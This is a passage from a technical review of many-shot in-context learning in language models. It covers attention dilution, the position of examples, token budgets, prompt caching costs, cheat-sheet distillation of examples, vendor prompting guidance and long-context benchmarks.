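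They tested the idea on LongChat, an open 7-billion-parameter model with a 32,000-token window, using the task of counting how often the letter A occurs in five candidate answers. The average attention weight on each query token fell as the number of examples grew. They then fixed the number of examples at 100 and added blank spaces after each one. Attention to the query and accuracy both fell as they added more spaces, although the spaces carried no information.

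This rules out repeated information and noisy examples as the cause of the drop. It does not show that reduced attention to the query is the cause, because the spaces also reduce attention to the examples and move most of them further from the query. A small share of attention to the query in one layer is also not necessarily harmful in a model with many layers, since residual connections carry the query's information forward.

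Their remedy, FocusICL, gives zero weight to the example tokens with the lowest attention scores, but doesn't filter the query. It also divides the examples into batches that can't attend to one another. The query attends to each batch separately, and FocusICL combines the results, giving more weight to batches with higher attention scores. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, over five benchmarks for LongChat and Vicuna-7B.

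| Method | LongChat | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with many examples | 51.3 | 59.2 |
| Number of examples chosen on a validation set | 52.0 | 59.9 |
| Filter only | 53.5 | 60.4 |
| Filter and batches (FocusICL) | 56.1 | 62.4 |

The filter removes competing tokens without moving anything, so its gain of one to two points is fair evidence for dilution. Batching also reduces competition, but Yuan and colleagues renumber the positions so that every batch appears to stand directly before the query, which makes the earliest examples seem as close as the latest. The extra gain from batching could therefore come from less dilution, shorter apparent distances, or both. Shorter apparent distances alone had helped in An and colleagues' tests of STRING.

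Salim and colleagues offer dispersed attention as one explanation for their plateau, but they did not measure attention. Gao and Gao also found that reader heads give matching examples a nearly fixed total weight, which complicates the argument because λ would then not keep rising with every new example. Gao and Gao's prompts had at most eighteen examples, so the two results may apply to different prompt lengths.

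A more recent method avoids the problem by choosing the number of examples for each query. According to *AdapShot* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer 86.4% of the time with about 60 examples chosen this way, compared with 67.9% with a fixed 256. In one comparison, a one-billion-parameter model did worse with 128 examples than with none on all four tasks. These results are good evidence that the best number varies, but they don't identify the cause, because the method changes the number, the length and the choice of examples together.

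### Whether the earliest examples drop out

In their main experiment, Salim and colleagues took examples from the top of the dataset until they had used up the token budget. In a second version, they drew the same amount at random. The scores did not differ reliably (p = 0.31), but this comparison does not necessarily show whether models neglect early examples.

But a model that ignored early examples would pass this test too. If it used only the last quarter of its prompt, that quarter would contain a similar number of examples of similar quality with either method, so the scores would be about equal. They would also be about equal if the model used the whole prompt. The test shows that the order of examples in the dataset did not create the plateau, but it doesn't compare the effects of early and late examples. Salim and colleagues note that random sampling doesn't control which examples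 are closest to the query.

Baek and colleagues did compare positions. They arranged the examples so that those most similar to the query came last, then first, then in random order. Average scores barely moved:

| Order of the examples | Summarising | Translation | Reasoning | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.310 | 0.553 | 0.650 | 0.539 |
| Most similar first | 0.307 | 0.557 | 0.641 | 0.534 |
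| Most similar last | 0.309 | 0.552 | 0.648 | 0.539 |

All the differences are within the variation between repeated runs. This would be strong evidence against the loss of early text if the most similar examples were the ones that mattered, but in most comparisons in the same study, prompts made up of similar examples did no better than random ones. The position of the similar examples can therefore hardly matter, even if the model does lose early text.

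A rising accuracy curve is better evidence of whether a model uses distant examples than a flat curve is. A flat curve could mean either that the model ignores the added examples or that they are redundant. When examples come in random order, the last 750 of 1,000 are themselves a random sample of 750, so a model that ignored the first 250 would score the same with 1,000 examples as with 750. On Clinic-150, the 80,000-token Llama crossed the saturation threshold between those counts, so its accuracy was still rising. The first 250 examples, some 17,000 to 22,000 tokens from the query, must therefore have contributed something. They could have done so indirectly, by changing how the model processed later examples, but the experiment with blocks suggests that such long-distance links between examples add little.

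Bertsch and colleagues also included each test query among the examples with its correct label, so the model only had to find it and copy the label. With 250 examples, or roughly 6,000 tokens, the two long-window Llama models were right about 98 to 99% of the time. With 25 examples, the 32,000-token model had scored 96.6% and the 80,000-token model 98.2%, so adding examples raised the first score and lowered the second by only 0.3 points. If the models had been unable to use the first fifth of the prompt, they would have had to answer a fifth of the queries from other examples, and would probably have scored several points lower. However, an exact copy of the query is the easiest example to find, and 6,000 tokens is a small part of either model's window.

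Beyond that length, the evidence is indirect. In Salim and colleagues' experiment, scores fell as the input grew past half of the context window, the same range in which Veseli and colleagues had seen the start of the input lose its advantage. The shared threshold suggests that position may play a part, but the models differ, and Qwen's answers also grew longer in that range, which shows that something besides position goes wrong.

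Wrong labels could separate the explanations more cleanly than moving or deleting examples. An experimenter would give wrong labels to the first half of the examples in a long list in one version of the prompt and to the last half in another, keeping the length, distances and number of errors the same. If the model used both halves equally, accuracy would fall by about the same amount in both versions. If it neglected the early half, errors there would do little harm. This test could also work on a plateau, where deleting redundant examples from either half might change nothing, because wrong labels can lower accuracy even when more correct ones no longer raise it. Baek and colleagues' results suggest that corrupting half the labels is enough to have an effect, but they did not vary the position of the errors.

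## Experiments under a fixed token budget

Longer prompts cost more and take longer to process, and past some length the added tokens stop improving the answers. Prompt writers therefore must choose which examples to include. To compare these choices fairly, researchers fix the number of tokens and vary the content.

### Many short examples or a few long ones

Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested whether a budget goes further with many short examples or with a few long ones. They limit the whole prompt to *T* tokens:

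$$L(I) + L(t) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(d_i) \le T$$

*L* is a length in tokens, *I* is the instruction, *t* is the new question with its passage, and each *d*<sub>i</sub> is an example. If the instruction and the question take up 300 tokens, a budget of 4,000 leaves room for 56 examples of 66 tokens each or 7 examples of 470 tokens each.

Their main dataset was Beat the AI, a set of reading-comprehension questions that people wrote to defeat existing question-answering systems. Each example has a question, a passage and an answer. They sorted about 30,000 examples by length and picked four groups with clear gaps in length between them. For each prompt, they drew examples at random from one group until the next one would have exceeded the budget. They ran every setup five times on each of six open models. The table gives each group's best F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer from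 0 to 100, with the number of examples in brackets.

| Model | No examples | 48–84 tokens each | 195–231 | 342–377 | 452–487 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 30B | 56.4 | 67.9 (51) | 64.5 (18) | 63.3 (11) | 63.0 (4) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 38.4 | 59.5 (56) | 52.2 (15) | 48.3 (11) | 47.0 (7) |
| Phi-4 | 42.4 | 66.0 (51) | 57.5 (18) | 50.3 (10) | 48.2 (8) |
| Phi-4-mini | 44.0 | 58.0 (55) | 56.2 (15) | 55.6 (10) | 54.6 (7) |
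| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6 | 68.5 (48) | 66.8 (15) | 65.2 (11) | 64.0 (7) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.4 | 60.0 (41) | 58.2 (15) | 58.1 (10) | 56.8 (7) |

All six models did best with the shortest examples, which beat the longest by 3 to 18 points. Prompts that mixed examples of all lengths also scored below the best prompts of short ones. But a few examples gave much of the benefit. Four long ones raised Qwen 30B's score from 56.4 to 63.0, more than half the gain from 51 short ones.

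The budget was an upper limit, so the best prompts in two groups did not always use the same number of tokens. Qwen 30B's four long examples used less than 2,000 of the 4,000 tokens. Another three would probably have fitted, but they did not improve the score. The design also can't separate the effect of more examples from the effect of shorter ones, because the two changed together. Testing four short examples against four long ones would help to separate them.

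The advantage of short examples shrank on Natural Questions, which pairs questions that people typed into Google with whole Wikipedia articles. Even the shortest group had examples of roughly 500 to 1,400 tokens, so Perez and colleagues raised the budget to 30,000 tokens and tested only the four Qwen and Gemma models. Three of them did best with the shortest group. Within that group, the four models scored highest with 7, 10, 6 and 16 examples. At about 1,000 tokens each, those examples fill between a fifth and a half of the budget. Gemma 4B did best with a single example from the next-longest group, scoring 66.7, compared with 65.3 for six short examples and 63.5 for none. Its scores generally fell as the prompt grew, while those of the other models levelled off or fluctuated.

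Perez and colleagues suggest that each example gets less attention in a longer prompt and that models have trouble finding evidence in the middle, but they measured neither attention nor the effect of position. Alternatively, one or two examples may already show the model that the answer should be a phrase copied word for word from the passage. Further examples would then mostly repeat the same information, which could explain the plateaus but not Gemma 4B's decline.

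In a third test, the models had to judge whether one statement follows from another. Five of the six did best with one of the two groups of shorter examples, but scores with longer examples were close. Gemma 27B, for instance, scored 66.8 with 24 examples of 100 to 118 tokens and 66.1 with 14 examples of 210 to 411 tokens. The advantage of short examples therefore depends on the task, though long examples did not do better overall in any of the three tests.

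Other work also suggests that choosing examples because they are long is a mistake. In *Verb-ICL* (2026), pools of the longest examples did worse than random pools on both datasets tested. Examples about half as long, chosen for how much of the task's language they covered, beat the longest ones by 4.1 and 11.1 points. Short examples can also shorten the answers. In tests of *GRAD* (2025), a method that writes short examples for each question, models reached a limit of 256 output tokens less often than they did with retrieved examples. On reasoning tasks with such a limit, short examples may help partly because models finish more of their answers.

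### A cached set plus a few examples chosen for the query

Examples that resemble the query often help most, but choosing new ones for each query limits caching. The vectors for a fixed list of examples don't depend on the query that follows, so they can be stored and reused. Some companies offer caching as a paid feature. It works only for the part of the prompt that stays identical from the first token onwards.

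Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, combine the two approaches:

1. Choose a large general set of examples, put it after the instruction, and cache it.
2. For each query, find the 20 most similar examples in the full collection.
3. Add those 20 after the cached set, and put the query at the end.

They choose the general set either at random or with *k*-means clustering, which sorts items into groups of similar ones. In the clustering version, they group the test queries and pick the examples closest to the centre of each group. This requires many queries in advance, but not their answers.

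They estimate the cost from the number of attention scores the model has to compute. For a prompt with *c* cached tokens, *s* tokens of similar examples and *t* tokens of query, the costs are roughly

$$\text{no caching: } (c+s+t)^2 \qquad\quad \text{partly cached: } c(s+t) + (s+t)^2$$

Suppose that the query and each example have the same length, and take that length as the unit. With 200 examples, the uncached prompt takes 201², or about 40,400, units of computation, and the partly cached one takes 180 × 21 + 21², or about 4,200. With 50 examples, the figures are about 2,600 and 1,070. These ratios agree with the savings that Golchin and colleagues report, which were nearly twofold at 50 examples and tenfold at 200. By the same estimate, a fully cached prompt with 200 examples takes only about 200 units, so using 20 fresh examples takes much less computation than using 200 but about 20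 times as much as using none.

Golchin and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash with up to 200 examples on four tasks. The combined prompts matched or beat prompts of only similar examples. With 50 examples on a task of sorting questions into 50 types, the combined prompts did more than 11% better than the clustered set alone with Flash and more than 6% better with Pro. In choosing the right software tool for a request, similar examples alone were no better than no examples, while random examples helped and the combined prompts helped more.

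Caching requires the most relevant examples to sit directly before the query, which is also where a model with recency bias would use them best. Golchin and colleagues did not try other orders because they reasoned that order matters little in long prompts. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from the content of the 20 examples and how much from their position.

Selecting examples similar to the query is worth the extra computation only on some tasks. In *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) removed the 10% of examples least similar to the query from one copy of a prompt and the 10% most similar from another, then divided the score on the first copy by the score on the second. If accuracy is 80% without the least similar examples and 72% without the most similar, the ratio is 1.11. Averaged over prompts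 of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, the ratio was clearly above 1 for classification and close to 1 for mathematics and summarising. On classification, it stayed high when they replaced the removed examples with dissimilar ones that had the same labels, so missing labels do not explain the effect.

Examples also stopped helping at different lengths on the two kinds of task. On tasks with a high ratio, all twelve models, most of them released in 2024, improved up to about 16,000 tokens, and some began to decline at 32,000. On the other kind, many struggled even at 2,000 to 4,000 tokens.

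### One fixed set that stands in for the whole dataset

A developer who wants the whole list of examples cached can try to choose a better fixed list. The gradient-matching method of Zhang and colleagues rests on a hypothesis that the examples that work best in a prompt are also the ones that would work best for fine-tuning. The selection has three steps:

1. Take a small model, put a few trainable vectors where the examples would normally go, and train only those vectors on the full dataset for ten rounds.
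2. Before the training and after each round, record the gradient of every example, which is the change that the example would make to the vectors.
3. Build a list whose average gradient is as close as possible to that of the full dataset. Add one example at a time, then try up to 32 swaps.

In symbols, the method looks for the list *D*<sub>n</sub> of *n* examples that minimises

$$\lVert G(D_N) - G(D_n) \rVert_2$$

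where *D*<sub>N</sub> is the full dataset and *G* is the average gradient. Suppose that gradients had only two numbers and the average for the dataset was (2, 1). An example with gradient (3, 1) and another with gradient (1, 1) would each miss the target by 1, but their average is (2, 1), which matches it exactly. The method can therefore choose examples that complement one another, while a method that ranks examples singly can't.

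With 128 examples, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 58.1 over nine datasets using the chosen list, compared with 53.2 using random lists. About 70% of that gain came from two datasets, one on whether a sentence follows from another and one on writing computer commands. When Zhang and colleagues instead chose the list with the worst match, scores fell, often far below those of random lists, which is good evidence that the match matters. A simpler method, which picked the examples sharing the most words with the rest of the dataset, averaged only 44.1 and tended to choose long, similar examples.

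Selecting 128 examples from 50,000 took just under four hours for one dataset and just over five for another, mostly on eight high-end GPUs, but a developer has to do it only once per task. This fixed list comes first in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also tested adding four examples chosen for each query, placed between the list and the query. The combination did better than either kind of example alone on most datasets, but as in Golchin and colleagues' tests, it is unclear whether position played a part.

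Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, draw random sets of examples for each query and use the first set that a small trained model predicts will lead to a correct answer, instead of searching for the best list. On five classification datasets, this was up to 3.4% more accurate than strong methods that learn to select examples, and up to 23 times faster. However, because the examples change with the query, the prompt can't reuse a cached list.

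### Replacing the examples with a written summary

One way to save tokens is to replace most of the examples with notes. Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, give a model all the examples once and ask it to write notes for a test that it will have to take without the examples. They tell it to concentrate on the examples it finds hardest and leave out what it finds easy. Every later prompt contains the notes, two full examples that show the answer format, and the query, in that order.

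The experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on eight reasoning tasks, such as identifying a shape from its drawing commands or finding the error in a translation. The table shows average results, including those for three methods that retrieve eight examples similar to the query.

| What the prompt contains | Accuracy (%) | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 87.1 | 2,334 |
| All 100 or 150 examples | 91.0 | 42,461 |
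| 8 similar examples, matched by shared words | 86.9 | 2,024 |
| 8 similar examples, matched by overall meaning | 89.1 | 2,294 |
| 8 similar examples, matched on several aspects | 89.0 | 2,329 |
| Cheat sheet and 2 examples | 90.0 | 2,036 |

The cheat sheet came within a point of the full list's accuracy with about 5% of the tokens. The eight tasks have 787 test questions in total, so one point is about eight answers, and it is hard to tell which method is more accurate. Processing one task's 100 test questions took 288 seconds with 150 examples and 159 seconds with the sheet. The input cost $1.20 with the examples and $0.07 with the sheet, at the discounted price for cached tokens.

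Honda and colleagues chose the eight tasks because the full list beat eight examples by more than a point on each in a trial run. The results therefore don't apply to tasks where a handful of examples is enough. On maths and science questions, GPT-4.1 did no better with hundreds of examples than with eight. The sheet did better than the full list there, but no better than eight examples.

The sheets are readable, so a person can check and correct them. On a task about which noun a pronoun refers to, the sheet advised using world knowledge, and the model gave an answer when it should have said that the sentence was ambiguous. Deleting that advice and forbidding outside knowledge raised accuracy from 87.0% to 89.7%. The sheet for recommending films lists fifteen famous titles to choose when in doubt, which reflects a pattern in that dataset's answers more than a rule about which films are alike.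 That list would mislead the model on queries from another source.

*From Few to Many* found that a prompt with only the best examples could match a prompt with all of them, and the cheat sheet results support a similar conclusion. Much of the 42,000 tokens evidently repeated information that fits into a page or two of notes. This doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 neglected the examples at the start of the long list, because it had to draw on that list to write useful notes, although nobody has checked which examples the notes came from. The notes come first in the finished prompt, but at most about 2,000 tokens separate them from the query, so distance can hardly be a problem.

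Summaries may help even more when the examples are long. Rotman, Kopilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions*, classified snippets of sales calls that averaged more than 250 words each. Adding more full snippets made the models' results much worse. They then had a model turn up to 100 labelled snippets into a list of criteria or a task description, which used 99% fewer tokens than the snippets and raised their measure of accuracy by up to 7%. A less drastic option is to shorten the examples. *In-Context Learning as Rate–Distortion Optimization* describes a method that selects and trims them while checking that the trimming hardly changes the model's prediction.

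### Choosing a number of examples

The number of examples that works well for one task can work poorly for another. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of random examples given to Qwen2.5-72B from 128 to 1,024, its score on turning calendar requests into code rose from 38.2 to 52.7, but its score on judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 61.6 to 55.1. The longer prompts held roughly 55,000 and 44,000 tokens of examples, respectively, so a token budget alone would have given the wrong number of examples for one of the two tasks. That number has to be chosen by measuring how the score on the task itself changes as examples are added.

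Suppose a hotel chain wants to sort guests' messages into 40 categories and allows 12,000 tokens per message. The instruction takes 500 tokens, the longest message 300 and the answer at most 200, which leaves 11,000 for examples. At an average of 30 tokens per example, up to 366 fit. That average must include the label and the formatting. Zou and colleagues list an average of about 9 tokens per example for one dataset of short requests, but the number of examples they could fit into 128,000 tokens works out to almost 18 tokens each.

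The chain then tests six list lengths on 400 messages whose categories it knows, using several random sets and orders at each length and averaging the results. The accuracies here are invented:

| Examples | Tokens for examples | Accuracy (%) | Extra tokens per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 58 | – |
| 25 | 750 | 68 | 4,500 |
| 50 | 1,500 | 76 | 9,400 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 82 | 25,000 |
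| 200 | 6,000 | 85 | 100,000 |
| 350 | 10,500 | 85.5 | 900,000 |

The last column shows the added tokens divided by the added accuracy. Going from 100 examples to 200 adds 3,000 tokens to every prompt and gets 3 more messages in every 100 right, so each additional correct answer takes 300,000/3, or 100,000, tokens. If correcting a misfiled message by hand costs the chain as much as 200,000 tokens, 200 examples are worth using but 350 are not. If it costs as much as 50,000 tokens, the chain should stop at 100. Both choices leave nearly half or more of the token budget unused.

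The chain should also check that the gains are larger than chance would explain. On 400 messages, a gain of half a point is two messages, which could easily be luck, while three points is twelve messages. If switching from 100 examples to 200 corrected 20 answers and spoiled 8, the standard error of the difference would be about √28, or 5.3 messages, so the gain would be a little more than two standard errors. Testing the chosen length on new messages guards against having picked one that scored well by luck.

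The unused tokens leave room for other options, which the chain can measure and add to the table as new rows. Twenty similar examples placed just before the message would add 600 tokens. Cutting greetings and signatures might shorten each example to 20 tokens, so that 200 examples would take 4,000 tokens instead of 6,000, but it could also remove wording that helps the model. Results from another set of examples are a poor substitute for these measurements. Schoch and Ji, in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, found that earlier advice on how many examples to use does not always hold for other sets and orders. They also found that whether one example beats none depends heavily on which example it is.

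## Evidence from released systems: guidance, caching and benchmark scores

Before running tests like the hotel chain's, a developer can start with the prompting guides that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish for their models. These companies' prices and benchmark scores also influence how people build long prompts. The companies can test layouts on their own models before anyone else, but they publish few of those tests, so readers have to take much of the advice on trust.

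### How many examples the developers recommend

In *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic describes a few well-made examples as among the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of an answer. It recommends examples that resemble the real task, include unusual cases, and vary enough that the model doesn't pick up an accidental pattern. In a summer 2026 version of the guide, Anthropic recommended three to five examples. On another page, it suggests starting with one and adding more only if the output still falls short. In an older guide, it also recommended three to five, but said that more examples meant better performance, especially on complex tasks.

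Examples can also limit a model, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), a July post about its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic used to give the agent examples of how to use its tools, but found that they narrowed the range of approaches its newest models tried. It deleted more than 80% of the agent's system prompt for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 and measured no loss on its own coding tests. Anthropic also cut rules and repeated instructions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. The advice concerns tasks where the model should find its own way of working, unlike tasks such as sorting hotel reviews, where it should follow the pattern in the examples.

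Google recommends always including examples and testing how many work best, because the model may "overfit" its response to them if there are too many (Google's *Prompt design strategies*). But in its long-context guide, Google suggests trying hundreds, thousands or even hundreds of thousands of examples when a Gemini model isn't yet good enough at a task. The largest figure is hard to take literally, since even 100,000 examples would have only about ten tokens each in a million-token window.

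These recommendations can all be reasonable for different tasks. Three examples may be enough to show the format of an answer, while the Llama model that Bertsch and colleagues tested needed 500 to 1,000 before its accuracy leveled off on tasks with 50 or more labels. But neither company supports its numbers with a published curve of accuracy against the number of examples, and *Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide to its latest models, contains no advice on how many to use.

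### Where the guides place documents and queries

Anthropic and Google recommend similar layouts for long prompts. For inputs of more than about 20,000 tokens, Anthropic advises putting the documents near the top, above the examples, instructions and query. For Gemini 3, Google Cloud also recommends putting the question after the data, and suggests opening it with a phrase such as "Based on the entire document above". This is meant to help when the answer is spread over several places, because the model sometimes stops at the first relevant passage. However, Google recommends putting the model's role, the output format and the most important constraints at the start (Google's *プロンプト設計戦略*, the Japanese edition of its prompt design guide).

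In the summer 2026 version of its guide, Anthropic said that putting the query at the end could improve the quality of answers by up to 30% in tests. The figure is older than the models it accompanied, since Willison (2024) quoted the same sentence from Anthropic's documentation in *Long context prompting tips* in August 2024. Anthropic did not name the tasks or the measure of quality alongside the figure, and "up to" may describe a single best case.

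In an older published test of questions about a long document, better prompting raised Claude 2's score from 0.939 to 0.961, which removed 36% of its errors, and Anthropic concluded that users should include many examples. But adding examples made the results worse for information at the very end of the document. Anthropic suspected this was because the examples separated the last pages from the point where the model had to answer. If so, examples placed after a document have this drawback even when they help.

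OpenAI's advice on instructions has varied more. A general OpenAI help page recommends putting them at the beginning of the prompt. According to the outside summary *How to Master GPT-4.1 Prompts*, OpenAI recommended placing them before and after a long context for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, or before it if they appear only once. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* attributes its tips to "extensive internal testing". This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's advice, which is about queries rather than instructions, and the best layout may differ between the two companies' models.

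Developers can send their instructions to OpenAI's models in a separate field, and starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI places the contents of that field after the rest of the input. If a developer keeps 25 worked examples in the field and switches to GPT-6.2 without any other change, the examples would come after the query, which was the worst position in most of Cobbina and Zhou's tests. GPT-6.2 may handle that order better, but the guide includes no comparison. OpenAI recommends moving reusable instructions to the start of the input and gives caching as the reason.

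The Claude Code post contains the only direct statement about position in older models. Anthropic writes that earlier Claude models could be more likely to follow instructions at the end of their context than at the start, so its engineers sometimes gave the same instruction twice. They have since removed the repetitions. This fits the other evidence that position matters less in newer models, but Anthropic gives no measurements, and following an instruction is a different task from learning from an example.

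### What prompt caching rewards

A provider can reuse cached vectors only up to the first token that changes, so the order of a prompt affects its price. If a prompt has a guest's name followed by 200 examples, the provider can't reuse the vectors for any of the examples when the name changes. Putting the name after the examples lets the provider reuse all of their vectors.

Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, costs $10 per million input tokens, according to Conversion System's *Claude Fable 5 prompting*, and Lushbinary's *Claude Fable 5 Prompting Guide* puts the discount for cached input at 90%. A set of examples with 20,000 tokens therefore costs $0.20 in a call without caching and $0.02 in a call that reads it from the cache. Providers may also charge for storing the set. If the first call costs a quarter more than the ordinary price, the total for *n* calls in dollars is

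$$0.25 + 0.02\,(n - 1)$$

| Calls | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.20 | $0.25 |
| 2 | $0.40 | $0.27 |
| 10 | $2.00 | $0.43 |
| 1,000 | $200.00 | $20.23 |

These totals leave out queries and answers, which cost the same either way. They also assume the calls follow one another quickly, because stored vectors expire. OpenAI gives a cache setting of 30 minutes for GPT-6.2. If calls arrived an hour apart under such a limit, every call would incur the storage price, and 1,000 calls would cost $250, more than without caching.

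Short lists of examples may not qualify for a caching discount. Google requires at least 4,096 input tokens for caching on its recent Gemini models, which is about 150 examples of the length found in SST-5.

Cheaper tokens can change how many examples are worth including. In the hotel chain's invented results, going from 100 examples to 200 took 100,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer. With a 90% discount for reading from a cache, those tokens cost as much as 10,000 ordinary ones. If a corrected message is worth the price of 50,000 ordinary tokens to the chain, it should use 100 examples without caching and 200 with it. Even with caching, it should not use 350, because each further correct answer would cost as much as 90,000 ordinary tokens. Caching lowers the price of the examples, but they still take up the same space in the window and compete for attention.

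The caching discount also gives developers a reason to put fixed examples first, furthest from the query. With a 20,000-token set and a short query, the first example is about 20,000 tokens from the query, or 2% of a million-token window. That distance alone is probably harmless, since an extended Llama 2 model evidently still benefited from examples about that far back in Bertsch and colleagues' tests. Golchin and colleagues' method also keeps some examples close to the query, because it adds a few chosen for that query after the cached set.

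The examples are farther from the query when a long document stands between them. Suppose every call contains the 20,000-token set and a different contract of 30,000 tokens. Anthropic's recommended order puts the contract first, so the provider can't reuse the examples from its cache, and each call costs $0.50 for the examples and contract. Putting the examples first lowers this to $0.32 ($0.02 for the examples and $0.30 for the contract), which saves $180 over 1,000 calls. But the examples then lie between 30,000 and 50,000 tokens from the query, instead of within the last 20,000. The developer has to test both orders to find out whether the saving is worth any loss of accuracy. If only the question changes between calls, the developer can keep the recommended order and still save money, because the provider can cache the contract and the examples together.

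### What the long-context benchmarks ask

Benchmark scores allow people to compare released models if the models were run on the same test, but developers have often chosen different ones. In *HELM Long Context*, a September 2025 Stanford project, Mai and Attia found that Amazon had published results on two long-context tests for Nova Pro and none for Nova Premier, while Google had reported results on a third test for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They ran ten models from five companies on the same five tasks.

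| Task | What the model receives | What it has to do | How the answer is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER SQuAD | A question and many short passages | Answer from one passage | Match with the correct text |
| RULER HotPotQA | A question and many short passages | Combine facts from several passages | Match with the correct text |
| ∞Bench En.MC | An English novel | Answer a multiple-choice question about the plot | Right or wrong |
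| ∞Bench En.Sum | An English novel | Summarise the plot | Overlap with a reference summary |
| OpenAI-MRCR | A long conversation with several identical requests | Reproduce the answer to one of them, such as the second poem about tapirs | Similarity to the original answer |

In the novel tasks, the names of the main characters and other prominent details were replaced to keep a model from answering from memory. In the last task, the model also has to begin its answer with a given string and scores zero if it leaves the string out. A low score there could mean that the model couldn't find the poems, lost count of them, copied the right one badly or forgot the string.

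OpenAI-MRCR is the closest of the five to a prompt full of examples, because the model has to pick the right item from several similar ones. It is harder in one respect, because the model has to identify the item by its place in a sequence, whereas a model answering from worked examples can use any example that fits the query. Summarising a novel requires information from the whole input, but a summary can omit a chapter from the middle and still overlap well with the reference.

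Mai and Attia limited inputs to 128,000 tokens but counted tokens by splitting the text at spaces, so the limit was about 128,000 words. By Google's estimate that 100 tokens make 60 to 80 words, that is 160,000 to 213,000 model tokens. The models' windows ranged from 300,000 to 10 million tokens, so a full-length input would fill more than half of the smallest window and about 2% of the largest. If position sensitivity depends on relative input length, as Veseli and colleagues found, the models were tested under different conditions. The inputs are also too short to show what happens near the end of a million-token window. With only 100 inputs per task, small gaps between models may also be due to chance.

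### Learning from new material

When a long prompt contains examples, a model has to find the relevant passage and then apply it. Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University (February 2026) tested the second step with a benchmark called CL-bench. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing information that models could not have learned in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual of a new product. The 1,899 tasks ask a model to use that information, for example to decide a court case. Without the context, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do much better.

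The inputs are short by current standards, averaging 10,400 tokens with a maximum of 65,000. At about the average length, Queen and Zou found that newer models had largely lost their weakness in retrieving facts from the middle. The two results are compatible if models can find a rule when asked for it but often fail to apply it or to notice that it applies. Dou and colleagues found that ignoring the context accounted for a large share of the errors, but their headline results don't show where in the context the ignored material was, so these errors aren't evidence that models neglect early text.

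Length and difficulty also rise together in the benchmark.

| Kind of task | Average input (tokens) | Longest input (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with specialist knowledge | 8,300 | 60,000 |
| Following a procedure | 8,500 | 58,500 |
| Applying a system of rules | 12,200 | 62,200 |
| Discovering laws from data, or simulating a system | 16,700 | 65,000 |

Models solved only 11.8% of the last kind of task, their lowest score, and those tasks also have the longest inputs. But they often require a model to work out a law from observations, while the other tasks mostly state the rules outright, so either difference could explain the low score. Adding irrelevant text to the shorter contexts while keeping the tasks the same could separate the two explanations. Moving the needed rules to the start, middle or end of the context could test the effect of position.

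Models can sometimes make good use of long inputs. Google reported that Gemini learned to translate from English into Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 pairs of translated sentences. Its translations were about as good as those of a person who had learned from the same materials. The sentence pairs are worked examples, but the result doesn't separate their contribution from that of the grammar and dictionary. It also doesn't show whether the model used the first hundred pairs as much as the last hundred.
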